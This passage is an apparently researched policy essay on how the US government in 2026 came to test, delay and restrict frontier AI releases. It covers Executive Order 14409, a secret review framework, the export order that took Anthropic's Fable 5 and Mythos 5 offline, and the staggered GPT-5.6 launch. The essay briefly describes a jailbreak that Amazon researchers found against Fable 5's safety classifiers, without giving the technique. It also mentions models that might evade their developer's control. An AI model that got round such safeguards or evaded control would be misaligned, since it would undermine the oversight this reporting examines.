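At Britain's first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British institute later tested many models, but it still depends on developers' consent. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to make it wait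 for access.

In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in 2024, with the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration had created. They agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

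The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and continued the testing. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

The new agreements therefore improved coverage but not transparency. The Commerce Department's web page announcing them soon disappeared, and officials gave no immediate explanation, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report carried by ARY News. National Cyber Director Cairncross has also told the centre to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* in Value The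 Markets. Without those reports, the public cannot tell whether the tests found problems or whether the companies fixed them.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump nearly signed a slightly stronger order in May 2026. Some officials had compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves American medicines, although the draft disclaimed any licensing. The White House had already invited AI executives to the signing ceremony, but cancelled it after Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found that the order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the draft, except that it cut the maximum period of government access before release to partners from 90 days to 30.

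Section 3 of the order gave several agencies, led by the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, 60 days to build a review process.

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can hack.
2. They fix a threshold on that benchmark. A model above it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes this determination after consulting other officials.
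3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The stated aim is to promote innovation and to help secure critical infrastructure, and another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

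Under the White House text, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be much earlier than the public launch, the end point news reports often give. Suppose a company plans to give a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. The government could have it from 30 January, 61 days before the public does. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be taking part.

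Developers can't look up the threshold, because it is classified too. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public won't be able to comment on the criteria, though it usually can when federal agencies set standards. The easiest way for a company to find out is to tell the government about an unfinished model, so the secrecy helps bring companies into the voluntary process.

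The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tended to evade its developer's control, would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, but the order's 30-day window doesn't apply to them.

Companies that take part also accept some risks. The Congressional Research Service expects officials to ask more probing questions about a model's design and training data, and warns that federal systems holding such details could become targets for attackers. The choice of partners is also commercially sensitive, because a bank that gets a powerful model a month before its rivals has an advantage beyond security.

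The government conceded little in Section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without using an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. Much as Sacks had warned, Ropes & Gray thought companies could still come to feel obliged to take part, especially once their competitors had joined.

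### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026, a White House official announced that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline two days earlier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director hosted more than ten companies and that the White House had put no single department or official in charge of AI oversight.

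Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had decided to show the framework's details only to companies in the process. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it does not require anyone to publish the framework. An official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" material merely because it was unclassified.

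Outsiders therefore know the framework mostly from the order's list of what it should contain, such as rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and leaks by insiders. They do not know who counts as a trusted partner, or whether an allied government could be one.

The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to three people who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Testing before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. If one reaches the hacking ability that worried officials in 2026, the framework as described would not let them examine it before release. There is a case for the exemption, because open models were still less capable than the best American closed ones, and a review would have burdened the smaller developers that often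 build them.

Keeping the framework private also made it harder to join. Industry sources told Semafor that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about it (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers. There was no sign of its release by early December.

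### What asking can achieve, and where it fails

The best argument for asking companies to allow testing is that requiring it takes longer. Peter Kyle, later Britain's technology secretary, promised while campaigning in 2024 to "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. Meanwhile, British testers could keep examining models because companies let them. In the United States, officials produced the August framework in 60 days, while bills to make testing compulsory remained proposals.

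Asking also gives officials access that no American statute guarantees them. In July 2026, before the framework was complete, Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release, according to Forlini. Developers also know their own models best, so officials benefit from their expertise. However, the three companies that commented on the draft framework are also the ones it is most likely to cover, so officials can't easily get their knowledge without giving them influence.

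Voluntary testing covers only the companies that agree to it. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, and one gap can undo much of the benefit. If one company holds a model back for 30 days so that hospitals and banks can patch their software, but a competitor releases an equally capable model on day five, attackers can use the competitor's model and the remaining 25 days protect hardly anyone. Defenders have only until the first developer releases such a model, and that developer may be in another country or may never have received a request.

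Better drafting would fix some of the other problems. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, suit the signatory's type of business, and require public proof, such as a report six months later. A deadline in the Seoul text would have greatly shortened the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Breaking even a precise promise carries no penalty unless another law imposes one. Google drew criticism in 2025 partly because it had signed the Seoul commitments, and a developer that had never signed could have released the same model without breaking its word. If signing brings only a risk of embarrassment, a cautious company may prefer to promise little. Officials need a legal power to compel a company that refuses, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used one that Congress had written for exports.

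## How a refused request became an order: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Officials then asked the company to withdraw the models, it left them running, and the Commerce Department sent its order. By Friday night, Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer. The order and both sides' public statements are easy to check, but most of what is known about Friday's phone calls comes from unnamed sources. The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic refused to do.

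### Before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with strong safeguards. These included *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block anything that looks like help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Mythos models to find and patch flaws in their own software.

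Glasswing members had been using an earlier Mythos model since April, and officials were already uneasy about who had it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations due to get access, many of them abroad, and that officials approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China.

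Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over that firm. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut the firm off without any such threat. Either way, Anthropic did what officials wanted and no order followed. But the episode damaged trust, and The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

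The launch of Fable 5 seems to have caused less friction beforehand. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's staff, outside firms, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the 9 June launch date several times and heard no objection.

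### 11 and 12 June

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, raised the alarm. Its researchers found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials scheduled about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent the same day.

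Herrera and Nolan heard that version from sources familiar with Amazon, but other accounts differ. According to the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the Financial Times dated Jassy's conversation with officials to Friday and understood it to be about frontier models in general. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials were in effect having the model tested after its release. Axios also reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

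An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to talk Anthropic into pulling the new model. A source at Anthropic described a more sudden start, in which the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no further details. The models were still running at 2:30 p.m., when that deadline would have expired.

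Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held several calls with senior officials and argued that Amazon had found only a narrow gap in the safeguards. On one call, Bessent reportedly told Amodei that he was making a bad decision.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company. It required a separate licence before Anthropic could export either model to any country or transfer it to any foreign person anywhere. Reuters journalists who saw a copy reported that the stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to their report, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that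 the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

### Why a bar on foreigners shut out Americans too

The letter did not prohibit Americans from using Fable 5. But under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as exporting it to the foreigner's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*. A Canadian using the model in Ohio would therefore need a licence, just as one in Toronto would, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply.

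To block only foreign users, Anthropic would have had to check each user's nationality. It had no reliable way to do that in real time and little time to build one, because the order took effect immediately. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom needed the models for their work. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, so applying for a licence for each foreign user was unworkable. Shutting off access for everyone was the only way to be sure of complying that night.

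With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built a service for verified Americans. A ban covering only the countries Lutnick named would also have been easier to obey, since the company already prohibited use from within China. The shutdown therefore resulted from both the order's immediate effect and its worldwide scope. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described that scope as "without precedent" for these legal grounds.

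Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the general shutdown was deliberate, and that officials wanted Fable 5 gone for everyone and knew the order would achieve it. Some evidence supports this. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amodei told Lutnick on Friday evening, "This means we can't have the model out", and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point". The exchange, which thezvi quotes, comes from unnamed people familiar with the call. It also fits officials' requests for a withdrawal throughout that day.

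### What each side says happened

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest on-the-record official account in a post on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused, saying the risk was not serious, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls. Sacks denied any link to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its AI. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes him as writing, "The ball is in Anthropic's court."

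Anthropic published its account on the night of the order, and people close to the company have since added to it. The table separates what the two sides agree on from what they dispute.

| Question | The government's side | Anthropic's side | How firm is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials ask first? | Yes, for hours | Yes, with a 90-minute deadline | Both sides agree that they asked, but the timings come from unnamed sources |
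| What did they ask for? | A fix or a withdrawal | In the first call, only a withdrawal | Disputed: Sacks's public post against an unnamed source |
| Did Anthropic refuse? | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak | The company never refused to fix anything | Disputed, though the models did stay up until the order |
| Did officials explain the danger? | They told Amodei about the jailbreak | They gave no details at first, and later only spoken evidence | Anthropic complained publicly that it had only spoken evidence. Its account of the first call comes from unnamed sources |
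| Had officials accepted the launch? | They had told Anthropic it would be the first test of the new executive order | They had tested the safeguards and approved the release | Anthropic has described the testing publicly. The rest is less certain |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It opened up dangerous hacking abilities | It produced minor results that other models could match | Disputed |

Anthropic and the administration may disagree about whether the company refused partly because they differ on what counts as a fix. Anthropic needed days to train a better classifier, so the only thing it could realistically do within 90 minutes was take the model down. It could have declined to do that but still been willing to repair the fault, and officials could have taken this as a refusal. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem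 outright and said it would do nothing, which a source close to the company denied. Anthropic's public statement that night called the finding too minor to justify a recall, so officials were probably right that the company did not share their alarm.

Anthropic also knew more than its complaint about having no details suggests. Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak, and by Friday night Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. But the government had not explained in writing what worried officials and why, so Anthropic could argue about Amazon's evidence but had to guess how officials had interpreted it.

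The claim of approval is weaker. Anthropic told Axios that it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters the same. But according to the White House, companies needed no permission to launch, so Anthropic may have mistaken a friendly response or silence for approval. The government has no formal process for approving a release, which would make that mistake easy.

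Officials were also vague about what had gone wrong. Albergotti reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos contributed to the decision. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when the two sides discussed the jailbreak and the export controls. The suspicion probably concerned the Korean telecommunications firm, which Anthropic had already cut off. Semafor later linked its own report to that firm in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

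The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic's leaders could be reached. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had reported that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

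Outside security experts mostly agreed with Anthropic about how serious the jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Most of them had probably not seen the report, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders wanted the models back than of what the jailbreak could do.

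### Eighteen days to a full release

Senior Anthropic technical staff reached Washington by that Sunday and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, where National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, while many AI security experts thought no company knew how to build them.

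It was unclear what else would satisfy the government. On the night of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were ready, a condition Anthropic could not meet by repairing Fable 5. Sacks, however, wrote that the matter should be easy to resolve once the company acted. Another source thought a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister, reportedly asked for an exemption for British users, and the administration turned him down.

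Then the talks improved. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei helped reduce friction by taking a hands-off role. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. It had recently filed for a stock market listing, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that open hostility with the administration could have endangered the listing.

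On Friday 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 named US companies and agencies, including their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if officials cared more about who could use a model than about what it could do, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

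The rest of the order ended on Tuesday 30 June, 18 days after it began, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. By then the company had trained a classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, even though the administration denied running a licensing system.

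In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to proactively look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

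The company published its own, longer list the same day, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It made four commitments:

1. **Access before release.** Government testers will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
2. **Fast warnings.** Anthropic will investigate serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly, notify officials, and share its new safeguards for testing. It will also show officials its reports on threats before publishing them.
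3. **Resources for joint research.** The company will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
4. **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with officials and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Parts of this were not new, since Anthropic had been letting the government test models for nearly two years. But its earlier voluntary commitments carried no penalty, whereas breaking these risked renewed export controls. Journalists reported no deadlines in his letter, and the word "cooperate" leaves officials plenty of room to decide what counts as failure.

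Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale would have given the two sides something more useful to argue about on 12 June. However, Anthropic had a stake in the design, and the first criterion favours Anthropic's argument because a jailbreak scores low if weaker models can already do the same thing. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI was not in the first group of partners.

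When the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to expand access to Mythos 5, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on extending access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

### The steps officials skipped

Under responsive regulation, officials would have warned the company, explained what was wrong, given it time to fix the problem and tried a milder sanction before the ban.

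Anthropic received a warning only hours before the letter. Its sources put the first call about Fable 5 at 1 p.m., four hours and 21 minutes before the letter. If the official who described talks early on Friday is right, the company had most of a working day. The earlier threat of export controls was hardly a warning about Fable 5, because it concerned which organisations had Mythos. A company that had settled a complaint about one customer would not expect action against its public model to follow.

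Officials gave Anthropic only some of their reasons, by phone. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had and whether Anthropic had seen it. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) also asked whether officials had requested a voluntary pause, how long they had waited, and what would persuade them to lift the order. The members wanted answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order.

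Anthropic had 90 minutes to make a repair, and no developer can train and test a new classifier in that time. Sacks's choice between a fix and a withdrawal would have been real only if Anthropic could have withdrawn the model just until the repair was ready. Neither side has described an offer that included a date for the model's return.

Officials also skipped the middle step. They had no fine to use, but they could have issued a narrower export order. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted named organisations and Anthropic's staff, and nothing obvious prevented him from including those exemptions on 12 June, when officials already had a list of organisations they had approved for Mythos. They could also have left Mythos 5 out of the order. Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, and thezvi argues that extending the order to Mythos needlessly interrupted people's work patching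 software. The best counterargument is that officials also distrusted Anthropic's control over who had Mythos, and did not want to draw up exemptions on a Friday afternoon.

The government mainly justifies the order by saying that it had asked first. White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of requests, and one told Axios that "our hands were tied". This would be persuasive if the jailbreak had given the public the abilities of Mythos 5, because every hour would have mattered. But an emergency is a better reason for a short deadline than for a missing explanation, since telling Anthropic exactly what was wrong would have helped it respond faster. The order also came almost three hours after the reported deadline had passed, which was enough time to send the evidence.

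Officials also said that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. This argument is weaker, because the voluntary review in that order did not yet exist on 9 June, and Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before releasing it.

Anthropic could itself have provided the missing step between request and order by pausing Fable 5 for a few days. Even thezvi, who considered the government's case nonsense, thought the company should have taken the model down while it argued. In hindsight, a short pause would probably have harmed the company less than 18 days under an export order. But Amodei did not know that on Friday afternoon, and agreeing would have meant recalling a product because of a phone call.

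## How one order gives later requests their force

The June order against Anthropic showed other developers that officials would take a leading model offline and could do it within hours. After that, a company asked for a delay would probably think of a penalty even if the official didn't mention one.

### When it pays to comply

A company that thinks only about money will comply with a request when

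C < p × L + G

- C is the cost of complying, such as sales lost during a delay.
- p is the chance that refusing will bring an order. Strictly, it is the chance that refusing *adds*, since an order might come even if the company complies.
- L is the loss that an order would cause.
- G is the value of the good relations with officials that the company would lose by refusing.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company expects to earn $30 million a week from a new model, and officials ask it to wait two weeks. An order would cost the company $1 billion, and it values officials' goodwill at $20 million.

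| | Before the first order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that refusing brings an order (p) | 1% | 20% |
| Expected loss from an order (p × L) | $10 million | $200 million |
| Value of good relations (G) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total cost of refusing | $30 million | $220 million |
| Response to a two-week delay costing $60 million | Refuses | Complies |
| Longest delay it would accept | 1 week | Just over 7 weeks |

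The request and the official's legal powers are the same in both columns, and only the company's estimate of p has changed. With these numbers, the company complies once p passes 4%, so it may comply even if it thinks an order is very unlikely.

A first order can raise L as well. Before June, a company might have expected export controls to cut off only its foreign customers, but Anthropic lost its American ones too. How far p rises depends on why the company thinks officials acted. If OpenAI attributed the June order to the administration's bad relations with Anthropic, it would have felt safer than the table suggests.

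Officials also weaken their own requests when they issue orders unpredictably, because companies have less reason to comply if complying offers little protection from an order. Anthropic had already cut off a customer that officials distrusted, and it still received an order. Suppose the company in the example sees a 17% chance of an order even if it complies. Refusing then adds only three percentage points to that chance, worth $30 million. The total cost of refusing falls to $50 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the company refuses.

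The company may comply to keep officials' goodwill. If that goodwill is worth $80 million to the company, it accepts the two-week delay in both columns, so an outsider who sees it comply can't tell whether it feared an order or would have agreed anyway.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline, a source told Axios. On 24 June, Sam Altman told staff that the government had asked for a staggered release. He said agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

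The request came from two White House offices that had no power to stop the launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who could stop it, also spoke to Altman that Wednesday. The source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which summarises The Information's reporting, describes a sharper conversation. In that version, OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release, and Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off.

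Lutnick does not mention export controls in either account, though his letter had taken Anthropic's models offline only 12 days earlier. It was also unclear whose approval would be enough. A CNN report, republished by Egypt Independent as *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), found that AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge.

OpenAI launched the preview on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials were told who the customers were without being asked to approve them. Altman's memo supports Axios' account that the government approved them.

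In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending against hackers. It said it had complied because it believed doing so was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This suggests OpenAI thought refusing could delay or endanger the wide release, though it did not say whether it feared an order.

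OpenAI also gave a safety reason for caution. In its tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, which kept it below OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The company was still unsure what people might do by combining the model with other tools, and cited this as one reason for a phased release. But Altman announced the limited preview on X as "Bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch, so its safety concerns had apparently not led it to plan a launch restricted to government-approved customers.

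OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that federal reviewers had raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, and that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had taken part. Altman also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

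These comments suggest that the testing was more than a formality. However, Altman did not say what changed, so outsiders can't judge whether the wait removed a serious danger. He told CNBC that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go more smoothly. This review was fairly quick, but nobody outside the talks could understand the process.

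### Choosing who gets early access

A week later, CNBC reported that the arrangement was becoming general practice. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said that the administration was deciding which companies and other organisations could use new frontier models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through their programmes for giving defenders powerful hacking models.

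The same report described a new White House programme called Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for government and companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities together. One person said it would give the White House approval over which companies could get new models. According to one source, the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future rollouts. Gold Eagle had launched only that week, so CNBC's sources were largely describing a plan.

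A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The official said testing and meetings were "voluntary" and "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That could be true in law even if CNBC's sources were right about the practice. The executive order says developers and the government should choose early partners together, but a requirement for explicit approval would give officials a veto.

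Anthropic's actions in September fit CNBC's account. The company made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a set of American organisations, and said it was coordinating with the government to add more partners at home and abroad. But Anthropic had promised closer cooperation to get the June order lifted, so its behaviour may be weak evidence of how companies that never received an order behave.

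A veto over customers can do more damage than a short delay, which affects every customer alike. Foreign rivals can also make waiting more harmful. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." A customer left off an American list might switch to the Chinese model and never come back, which raises C.

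### The request about British testing

According to Politico, Cairncross's office made the September request to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Stan reported that an American official told Politico "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet the British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June. Either American testers had also gone first with Fable 5, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

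Anthropic appears to have complied. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1. OpenAI declined to comment, and whether it complied is not publicly known. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished testing framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December, there was no public report that the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or that the White House had dropped the request.

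Anthropic lost no American sales by making British testers wait, and the burden fell mostly on the institute. C in the model was therefore close to zero, so even a modest wish to please the White House would be enough for Anthropic to accept the request. The episode shows how little officials need to say when the burden falls mostly on someone else, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic feared another order.

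No similar request became public between October and early December. Officials may have stopped making them, companies may have restricted models before anyone asked, or companies may have kept the requests quiet. The June and September requests both became public when people told journalists about them, though OpenAI confirmed the June one a day later.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and might wait longer if it was "not satisfied" by January. The company also limited its employees' use of the model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported no government request behind the decision. Amodei said that the filters meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for a model this capable. He also hoped to set an example for other companies,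 and suggested that Congress could let the government's testing centre decide when a pause was warranted.

### The case that this is de facto licensing

Adam Conner makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The administration decides what standards models must meet, who can use them early and when the public gets them. Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The June order serves as "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models", and OpenAI must have noticed it.

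Some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the system as "de facto involuntary licensing". It added that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, apparently not even the administration. If so, developers had the burden of a licence without its main benefit, since applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the conditions beforehand.

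Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, worried that orders could delay even models that officials never ask about. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, he argued that companies will "slow-walk new models" if orders are arbitrary and unexplained. Every model has flaws that need patching, so every developer would have some reason to fear an order.

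On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked what legal authority officials relied on when they told a developer to change a model, even informally (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They asked specifically about cases where officials raised the prospect of export controls if the developer refused. Such a conversation would make a voluntary review compulsory in practice, though the senators' question does not prove that one took place.

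### The case that companies want to cooperate

OpenAI began working with officials before the June order, so the threat cannot explain why it started. Developers also hold models back for their own reasons. Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model to selected partners in April, before any order and apparently by its own choice. Anthropic's November delay was much longer than the one OpenAI accepted in June.

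Government testing can also help companies. Officials may know about threats that a company has missed, and a company that has cooperated will be in a better position if something goes wrong. Just Security notes that industries frequently accept voluntary regulation, usually out of self-interest. Altman argued similarly in July that a company that wants broad access to a powerful model needs to be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

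OpenAI still sounded content in September, when it was preparing to release Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for hacking ability. Altman called the government's review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). But he said so while Lutnick was interviewing him at an international meeting, so we can't tell from his praise whether he wanted the review or was afraid of Lutnick.

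The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the process. OpenAI seems to have accepted testing fairly willingly, but not the government choosing its customers. In a June post on X, quoted by the cybersecurity news site teiss, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." For GPT-5.6, then, "de facto licensing" describes the restricted launch better than it describes the testing.

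### What would settle it

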